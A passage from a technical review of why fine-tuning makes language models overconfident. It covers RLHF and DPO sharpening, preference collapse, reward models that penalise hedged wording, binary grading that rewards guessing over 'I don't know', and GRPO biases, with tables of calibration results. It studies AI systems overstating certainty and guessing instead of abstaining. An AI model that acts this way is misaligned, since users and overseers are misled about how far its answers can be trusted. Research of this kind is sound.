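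They then measured the model's confidence in each answer in three ways: the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They did this for all four options of every MMLU question, so most of the answers they attributed to the model were wrong, and it would have chosen few of them.

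All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the user gave it. On average, confidence was higher by 15.8 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 by the stated percentage and 26.8 by the phrases. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when the user gave the answers, and 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have given them.

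GPT-5.2 behaved the same way, with rises of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. So did the six open models on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

This result is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Sycophancy should have made the model more confident in the user's answers than in its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to give it. That inference has some merit in ordinary use, since a model tends to produce the answers to which it assigns the highest probability, but it had no basis in the experiment because the researchers had chosen the answers.

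The two versions also differed slightly in wording. The model was asked how confident it was that "your answer" was correct when the answer was in its own turn, and that "the answer" was correct otherwise. That word could explain some of the effect, though this would still be a bias towards answers described as the model's own.

The finding suggests an easy remedy, which is to paste the chat model's answer into a new user message and ask there how confident the model is in it. The table gives the average ECE over the six models with and without this change.

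| Measure of confidence | Base model | Fine-tuned, answer in the model's turn | Fine-tuned, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Changing the speaker removes about half of the calibration gap between base and fine-tuned models when confidence is measured by the probability of "true", and most of it when confidence is measured by percentages. With phrases, the change leaves the fine-tuned models better calibrated than the base models.

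The fine-tuned models' forecasts are still not good, even with the answer in the user's turn. A model that ignored the questions and gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The fine-tuned models' average Brier scores were 0.208, 0.352 and 0.181, so only the last, for phrases, beat that baseline, and only slightly. The remedy reduces overconfidence but doesn't give users a number they can rely on. It also leaves the model unchanged, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues acknowledge.

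### Which stage of fine-tuning does the damage?

Comparing a base model with a finished one can't show whether preference fine-tuning worsens calibration, because the finished model has also been instruction-tuned. The few comparisons that separate the effects of these two stages have conflicting results.

Zhu and colleagues, who had used Pythia to study scale, used LLaMA 7B to study fine-tuning. They first instruction-tuned it for three epochs, or passes through the data, and calibration generally got worse with each pass. It worsened most with Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written tasks. It worsened less with OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers had written, even though the researchers cut the two sets to the same size. They attribute the difference to Alpaca being less varied, with many near-repetitions of the same few tasks.

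They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Three epochs of PPO did not worsen calibration on any of the tests they had used for Pythia. They concluded that instruction tuning harms calibration and that RLHF has little effect on it.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared the Mistral 7B base model, a version of it after SFT, and that version after DPO. They measured sampled-answer confidence on mathematics and factual questions. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was clearly overconfident.

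Their theory predicts this, since SFT keeps the pretraining loss. DPO's loss isn't a proper scoring rule for answers, so the argument for calibration no longer applies.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a third comparison. It tested stated confidence in Llama 3 8B after SFT and again after PPO, using three sets of questions, each with and without chain of thought. PPO lowered the ECE in five of the six cases. On school mathematics with chain of thought, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, which looks like strong evidence that RLHF improves calibration.

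But accuracy on those problems also rose, from 54.8% to 73.9%. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the model's average confidence on the mathematics problems rose slightly after PPO, from 98.5% to 99.6%, and its ECE improved because it got more questions right. The sum of accuracy and ECE rises by 1.0 to 1.5 points in all six cases, including the one where accuracy fell. The model's confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.51 before PPO and 0.52 after.

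The three comparisons differ in almost everything that could matter:

| Model | Preference method | Confidence measured | After instruction tuning | After preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO, small set of added parameters | Token probability | Generally worse | Little further change |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, all parameters | Sampled answers | Fairly well calibrated | Clearly overconfident |
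| Llama 3 8B | PPO | Stated | No base model for comparison | Lower ECE, slightly higher confidence |

Zhu and colleagues' neutral result for RLHF is the easiest to explain away. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the harm to calibration, with later epochs often changing the ECE by only about 0.001. RLHF may therefore have looked harmless because LoRA limited how much it could change the model. RLHF also started from a model that three epochs of Alpaca had already damaged, so it may have had less effect than it would have had on a better-calibrated model.

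Their result for instruction tuning needn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' theory either. A proper scoring rule favours calibration on new questions only as long as the loss on those questions keeps falling. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because their developers keep training for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise. Three passes through a small, repetitive dataset could make a language model overconfident in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this account, since training on OpenAssistant improved LLaMA's calibration on MMLU in the first epoch and harmed it later.

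The Mistral comparison is the best available evidence that preference fine-tuning itself harms calibration, because its last two models differ only in DPO. However, it covers only one line of 7-billion-parameter models. Its preference data also came from GPT-4's judgments, as did the rankings that Zhu and colleagues used, so neither study tests the original form of RLHF with human raters. Instruction tuning can also harm calibration, depending on the data and the length of training. The six pairs can't show which stage is responsible, because the finished models had been through all of them.

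### Does fine-tuning only distort the numbers?

An overconfident model may still have good information about which of its answers are doubtful. It might give 99.9% confidence to answers that are right nine times in ten and 97% to answers that are right two times in three. Both numbers are too high, but they rank the answers correctly, so someone could convert them into accurate probabilities. On this view, fine-tuning distorts the model's confidence levels but leaves its underlying knowledge intact.

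The simplest translation is temperature scaling. It replaces the probability *p*ᵢ of each option by

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where *T* is the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution without changing which option comes first. With four options and the rest of the probability spread evenly, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99.9% into 89% and 97% into 68%.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's RLHF models appeared badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different evaluations. This is good evidence for the readout view. One number can't give a model knowledge about thousands of separate questions, so the fine-tuned models must have kept most of the information they needed to be well calibrated, and RLHF had mainly made their probability distributions too sharp.

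More recent models can be harder to recalibrate. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), which studies how to pass difficult questions from cheap models to expensive ones, found that GPT-4o Mini reported a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Temperature scaling leaves these scores at 1.0. A more flexible correction can replace them with the average accuracy of all the answers given a confidence of 1.0, but it can't separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

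Even so, a fitted correction worked well, keeping GPT-4o's ECE on new questions at or below 4.8% on every benchmark. The corrected confidence also helped identify errors. For example, when the researchers rejected questions on which a model's confidence was below 90%, the error rate on the rest fell to about 10% or less. The original confidence must therefore have kept some relationship to accuracy. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), whom Nakkiran and colleagues cite, reach a similar conclusion in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*.

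Müller and colleagues disagree, arguing that a polarised model has lost any signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that no later correction can restore it. This is true if the probabilities are identical. But 0.999 and 0.99999 fall into the same bin of a calibration plot, even though the first implies a hundred times the chance of error, so a plot full of near-certain answers doesn't prove that the signal is gone. How much of it survives has to be measured for each model, and the results for GPT-4o suggest that a good deal can.

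### Asking the model instead

Another way to recover the information is to ask the model how confident it is instead of using its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the probabilities the models stated in words were substantially better calibrated than their own probabilities for their answers, even after temperature scaling. The finding gave developers some reassurance, since it suggested that users could still get useful confidence estimates after RLHF by asking for them.

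Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' 2026 results seem to contradict this, because the calibration of stated confidence got worse along with that of token probabilities. For confidence stated as a percentage in the chat format, the average ECE was about 0.6.

The two studies made different comparisons, however. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in the same fine-tuned model and found that stated confidence was better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared one measure of confidence before and after fine-tuning and found that its calibration had worsened. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning damages token probabilities more than stated confidence. The 2026 test is also unusually severe because it requires a confidence for all four options, only a quarter of which are correct. A model that gives 85% every time has an ECE of 0.60 on that test, but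 an ECE of 0.05 if it rates only its own answers and 80% of them are right. An ECE of 0.60 on this test therefore doesn't show how far users can trust a chat model's stated confidence in an answer it has chosen.

Müller and colleagues' results more directly challenge Tian and colleagues' advice to ask models for a number. They asked fine-tuned models for a probability after long, reasoned answers to science and mathematics questions. The models kept giving the same few high values, which had no visible relationship with accuracy across the instruction-tuned models. Asking whether the answer was true and using the probability of "true" worked no better. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Tian and colleagues' advice may not carry over to current models writing long answers, because the models they tested are three years old and gave short ones.

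In Müller and colleagues' tests, accuracy did rise with sampled-answer confidence, which they measured from ten responses to each prompt. This was true across models and subjects, including models whose token probabilities had collapsed, probably because a model can assign very high probability to each answer once it has finished reasoning and still reach a different one the next time.

This is in tension with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often damages the calibration of this kind of confidence. The difference is partly due to the tests. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately, so the results include many wrong options that are easy to reject. They also summarised calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when a model is overconfident. If answers given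 with 50%, 70% and 90% confidence are right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the correlation is 1 even though confidence is 20 points too high in every bin.

Nakkiran and colleagues' results also depended on the task. With chain of thought, fine-tuned models were underconfident on school mathematics, as the base models had been, but overconfident on competition-level problems, where many samples can agree on the same wrong answer. Repeated sampling thus seems to keep more of the useful signal than token probabilities or stated confidence, but users still need to check the share of agreeing samples against problems of similar difficulty before reading it as a probability.

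## Why does optimising for preferences produce overconfidence?

Optimising for preferences produces overconfidence for two reasons. The objective behind RLHF and DPO concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, and it would do so even if raters never made a mistake. The reward also tends to be higher for confidently worded answers.

### What the objective rewards

In RLHF, the model earns a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for answer *y* to prompt *x* and pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, usually the instruction-tuned version. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, sets out this standard objective. For a single prompt it amounts to

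$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where *π* is the model in training, *π*_ref is the starting model and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(*π*/*π*_ref) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

To find the best possible model, define

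$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r* and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\bigr).$$

*Z*(*x*) doesn't depend on *π*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when *π* = *π*\*. The optimum is therefore the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescaled.

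Suppose the starting model gives a ship's launch date as 1912 with probability 0.6 and 1913 with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores "1912" one point higher. The odds in favour of "1912" start at 1.5 to 1. At *β* = 0.5, the reward multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability of "1912" to 0.92. At *β* = 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 0.999. If the reward score adds no information about the true date, the favoured answer is still right 60% of the time on questions like this one.

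DPO is designed to reach the same optimum. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* explains that DPO treats *β* log(*π*/*π*_ref) as the reward and fits it directly to the comparisons, so the same sharpening can occur.

After preference training, the probability a model gives an answer is part of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do, rather than a forecast. If "1912" is right 60% of the time, one other answer is right the rest of the time, and the model gives "1912" probability *q*, then pretraining's expected loss is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. This policy is better for someone who wants a single answer, because always answering "1912" is right 60% of the time, while drawing answers with probabilities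 0.6 and 0.4 is right only 52% of the time. But if the trained model gives "1912" a probability of 99.9%, a calibration plot will show severe overconfidence, because it compares that probability with the 60% accuracy as if it were a forecast.

The objective doesn't sharpen every distribution. For any two answers *a* and *b*, the optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

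RLHF sharpens the model's distribution over answers when the answer that is already more likely also gets the higher reward. This is probably the usual case, because developers typically build the reward model from a similar language model, and both should tend to favour the right answer. Equal rewards don't change the odds, and a higher reward for the less likely answer flattens the distribution or makes that answer the more likely one.

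This equation may also explain why Kadavath and colleagues could recalibrate Anthropic's RLHF models with a single temperature of 2.5. If the reward gap between two answers is *k* times their original log-odds, fine-tuning multiplies all log-odds by 1 + *k*/*β*, and a temperature of 1 + *k*/*β* reverses the change exactly. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to *k*/*β* = 1.5. If the reward gap also depends on something unrelated to the model's original confidence, such as style, no single temperature can reverse the change.

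Actual training stops well short of the optimum. The PPO runs in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* started with a penalty weight of 0.01 for Llama 3 8B. At that weight, a one-point reward gap would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) at the optimum. How much a particular model sharpens therefore also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and the formula gives only the direction of the change.

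### Preference collapse

Developers usually fit the reward model so that the predicted share of raters who prefer *a* to *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))). A reward gap of one point therefore corresponds to a predicted share of about 73%. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equal probability. At *β* = 1, the optimum gives *a* a probability of 73%, matching the raters. At *β* = 0.5 the probability is 88%, and at *β* = 0.1 it is above 99.99%, even though about 27% of raters prefer *b*.

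Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame this effect, known as preference collapse, for the miscalibration of fine-tuned models. They describe it with the inequality

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x),$$

where *y*_w is the preferred answer, *y*_l is the rejected one and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer *y*_w. They argue that the collapse spreads from the training comparisons to answers the model has not compared before. On a multiple-choice question, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

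The inequality tends to hold, but not always. If the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of only 10%, a one-point reward at *β* = 0.5 raises it to 45%, still below the raters' 73%. Matching the raters wouldn't make a model calibrated either, because the share of people who prefer an answer can differ from the chance that it is true.

The step from preferred answers to multiple-choice letters is the weakest part of the argument. To support it, Xiao and colleagues report calibration errors of 14% to 20% for four models after preference fine-tuning, one with RLHF and three with DPO. But they chose these models for their poor calibration, and they say the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. The four models' results are consistent with preference collapse, but other causes could also explain them. A more direct test would be to train several copies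 of a model on the same data with different values of *β* and check whether the more collapsed copies were also worse calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Tomihari proposes how sharpening could spread between prompts. A language model turns each context into a vector of features and computes its token probabilities from that vector. The average cosine similarity between vectors from different samples was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When vectors are this similar, rewarding a token in one context also makes it more likely in others. The rewarded tokens come from the model's own output, so most of them already had high probability, and positive rewards raise it further. In Tomihari's experiments, the model's output distribution became more concentrated during reinforcement learning.

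This mechanism explains only part of each training update, and negative rewards have the opposite effect. It also doesn't fully explain the multiple-choice results, since few ordinary chat answers begin with a standalone letter such as "B".

### Reward models that favour confident wording

Sharpening explains the probabilities of answers, but a model may also overstate its confidence in words or numbers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested whether reward models encourage this. The researchers took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a confidence score, such as "Confidence: 8", to the end. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. The prompt began with an instruction explaining the scale.

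The most informative comparison used two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that RewardBench marks as rejected. When the researchers gave low confidence to the chosen answer and high confidence to the rejected one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. All the reward models tested had this bias, though its strength varied. It was weaker without the instruction explaining the confidence scale. A DPO model used as its own reward model also had the bias.

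A biased reward model can influence stated confidence only if the responses it scores during training include statements of confidence. None of the prompts in the ordinary PPO run asked for confidence. A second run used the same reward model but added the request to 25% of the single-turn prompts. The table compares the two runs for Llama 3 8B answering without chain of thought. As before, accuracy plus ECE serves as an estimate of average confidence.

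| Question set | ECE, ordinary PPO | ECE, with confidence requests | Average confidence, ordinary PPO | Average confidence, with requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.884 | 0.895 | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Science exams | 0.068 | 0.096 | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Common sense | 0.173 | 0.222 | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.548 | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.497 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
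| Professional knowledge | 0.408 | 0.495 | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Once the reward model could score stated confidence, training led the language model to give almost complete certainty on everything. Its confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, which is chance. When the researchers kept the confidence requests but used a reward model retrained to remove the bias, the ECE fell on all six sets. This is good evidence that the reward model caused much of the overconfidence.

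The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, whose average confidence rose by at most 1.5 points. It was trained with a penalty weight five times as large and a learning rate one-fifth as high, both of which should keep a model closer to its starting point. The reward model was also different, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

Newer reward models have a similar fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They compared how the models scored answers beginning "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should prefer the direct version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. All five significantly preferred the direct version of wrong answers. When the correct answer was hedged,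 the models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one dropped by an average of 22.6%.

The bias against hedging seems fairly superficial. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced it by removing one direction from the reward model's internal activations, the direction that separates hedged from direct wording. The reward models then scored direct wording higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they ranked them wrongly. They evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful, but the bias had overridden it.

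### Do human raters mark down doubt?

Reward models learn from people's comparisons of texts, so their bias may come from those people. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in four public preference datasets. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Raters seem to dislike doubt rather than to like certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty.

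This is weak evidence of bias, because the differences are small and Zhou and colleagues didn't control for whether the texts were correct. In another part of their study, chat models answered multiple-choice questions correctly 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they expressed doubt. If the preference datasets have the same pattern, raters could choose fewer texts that express doubt because those texts are more often wrong. At least one of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices.

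The reward model trained on these datasets penalised doubt much more strongly than the human raters did. Zhou and colleagues used it to score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities, leaving out the city's name so that correctness couldn't affect the score. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. On the usual scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings predicts that over 99% of raters would choose the plain one, a far stronger preference than any in the human data. The scores may be more extreme because unfinished sentences are unlike the answers in the training data, but the result suggests that reward models can exaggerate a slight tendency in their data.

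Language models showed a corresponding change. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often than doubt. These are old models, and the three versions may have differed in other ways.

The way developers collect comparisons may add to the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters under time pressure may rely on an answer's superficial features, and that a forced choice can hide a rater's uncertainty. A rater who can't check a launch date may well pick the answer that sounds more authoritative. This is plausible, but the dataset counts can't confirm it. Stronger evidence would come from showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge, separately for true and false answers.

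### Would perfect raters remove the problem?

Perfect raters would give a reward of 1 to true answers and 0 to false ones, however confident they sounded. Their judgments would teach the model some facts and discourage common errors, but on some questions the model still couldn't tell which answer was right. Suppose that, on a set of questions that look alike to the model, its preferred answer is right 60% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6 for that answer and 0.4 for the alternative. With this gap of 0.2, the optimal probability of the preferred answer is 0.69 at *β* = 0.5, 0.92 at *β* = 0.1 and 0.99 at *β* = 0.05, while accuracy stays at 60%.

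Perfect raters would not prevent the sharpening, but they would make it easier to correct. The average reward gap would depend only on how likely each answer was to be right, so if the starting model was calibrated, its more reliable answers would still end up with higher probabilities. A correction fitted on new questions could then recover the calibrated probabilities, unless the sharpened ones had become too extreme to tell apart.

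Ordinary comparisons can reward overconfidence even when raters know the truth. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, and these raters compare "I'm 100% sure" with "I'm 70% sure". They prefer the claim of 100% when the answer is right and the claim of 70% when it is wrong, so the claim of 100% wins 70% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these results will score that claim higher if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

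A comparison shows which report was better but not by how much. Under the Brier score, claiming 100% instead of 70% lowers the penalty by only 0.09 when the answer is right but raises it by 0.51 when the answer is wrong, so a model that is 70% confident scores better on average by reporting 70%. Counting wins ignores the size of these differences. Even raters who know the correct answers would have to score each report with a proper scoring rule, or judge a long record of forecasts together, to reward honest confidence.

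### Is a sharpened distribution harmful if confidence is reported separately?

A defender of preference fine-tuning can accept the mathematics but deny that it matters. People answer factual questions with what they think is most likely, not with a random draw from their beliefs, and if necessary they add that they aren't sure. A chat model that always answers "1912, but I'm only 60% confident" is more useful than one that answers "1913" in four conversations out of ten. On this view, the token probabilities are an internal detail, and a model's calibration should be judged by the confidence stated in its answers.

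This is a good defence of the sharpened answers, and Tian and colleagues' early results on stated confidence also support it. But it assumes that training leaves stated confidence accurate, and the Llama 3 experiment shows how the same reward can push it to the maximum. The defence also requires the model to state its uncertainty without being asked, because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. When Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI system's answer or look it up, the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

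Accurate warnings can help people reject an AI system's errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked on a joint task with an AI system. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty, only 69% of them fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of the flagged errors then fell by less, and the drop was not statistically significant.

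Sharpening also makes it harder to check a model's stated confidence. Repeated samples from the original model would split between "1912" and "1913", revealing its uncertainty. After fine-tuning raises the probability of "1912" to 99.9%, fifty samples would probably all be "1912" and would appear to confirm a claim of certainty.

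## Does rewarding correct answers instead of approval restore calibration?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes close to the perfect rater, since a fixed rule gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Sounding confident earns no extra reward, so RLVR lacks the bias that drove Llama 3's stated confidence to almost 100%. Models trained this way also tend to write long chains of reasoning, which give them a chance to catch mistakes before answering.

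But plain RLVR doesn't reward accurate confidence either. "It was 1912, I'm certain" and "It was 1912, but I'm guessing" earn the same reward, so the model has no incentive to overstate its confidence or to state it accurately. It does have an incentive to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and always gives 0 to "I don't know". Under such a grader, a model with a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the model believes about the answer, because every such grader accepts some answer, so at least one answer has a chance above zero of scoring 1.

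Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, but they suspect that even there "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing falsehoods. A model that admits ignorance will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails to find the answer.

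*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the same arithmetic applies to training when the reward is binary. There is some sign of this in tests of models that answer questions about a user's personal data, where *Omni-Persona* (2026) found that RLVR led models to answer more often but didn't teach them when to abstain.

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect

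$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which contradicts its own formula and would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) At 80% confidence, an answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The 10% guess at a birthday, which was worth making under binary grading, now loses 2.6 points on average.

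If the prompt raises the threshold to 0.9, the penalty becomes 9 points and the model that is 80% confident should abstain too. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and researchers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking for a probability. Answering well at a single threshold requires much less than full calibration. At *t* = 0.75, a model only has to separate the questions it has more than a 75% chance of getting right from the rest, and treating 76% and 99% alike doesn't lower its score.

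### How the training can raise confidence

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for RLVR. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σ*ᵣ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely.

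Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, producing one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the lucky guess gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the question contributes nothing to the update. The model therefore gets no correction on questions it always gets wrong, which is where high confidence is most misleading.

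Developers also often leave out the penalty that limited sharpening in RLHF by discouraging drift from the starting model. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) dropped it from their GRPO runs in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* and described this as common practice. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the most likely answer with probability 1, not just close to 1.

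Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding correct answers inherently makes models overconfident. They claim that, for a single question, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response unless training also rewards variety. This is too strong, since a model that divides its probability between two correct responses gets the same reward. A model that is certain of a correct response is also perfectly calibrated on that question. The argument is stronger for new questions. Ma and colleagues point out that a small change to a question can change the right answer while the model stays nearly certain.

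The training algorithm can also introduce bias. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast chance events, using the log-likelihood of the outcome as the reward. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so it should have produced calibrated forecasts. It did with PPO and RLOO, but models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

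For example, suppose that an event happens 70% of the time, that the model's forecasts are scattered around 70%, and that GRPO scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome. When the event happens, a forecast one percentage point higher than another scores about 0.014 better. When it doesn't happen, the higher forecast scores about 0.033 worse. These gains and losses cancel out on average, since 0.7 × 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.033 are both about 0.01. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the gains and losses the same size. Higher forecasts now score better in 70% of groups and worse by the same amount in 30%, so training keeps pushing the forecasts up. Comparing pairs of answers in RLHF has the same flaw.

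This bias can't fully explain overconfidence after RLVR, because most RLVR rewards don't score a forecast. But it shows that rewarding accuracy instead of human approval isn't enough for calibration if the algorithm distorts the reward.

### What happened to Qwen3

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems. During training, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up with almost the same high confidence in every answer.

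Ma and colleagues tested calibration on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities fell from 0.461 to 0.370. They argue that the lower ECE is misleading, because a measure restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

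These figures are inconsistent. The paper defines the overconfidence measure as one part of the ECE, so it can't be 0.505 when the ECE is 0.370. Perhaps the researchers averaged it over only the overconfident answers. The mean confidence of 0.98 can't come from the same measurement as the ECE, because at 42.5% accuracy it would imply an ECE of at least 0.555. It may come from other questions or from a different way of calculating confidence.

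Stated confidence is clearer evidence, and a second study also measured it. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, once on the same mathematics dataset and once on programming problems. The table gives each result before and after training. As with the Llama 3 results, accuracy plus ECE estimates average confidence.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC |
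|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics sets, Ma and colleagues | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 89.9% → 94.6% | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Seven mathematics sets, Fan and colleagues | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 91.1% → 90.5% | 0.644 → 0.775 |
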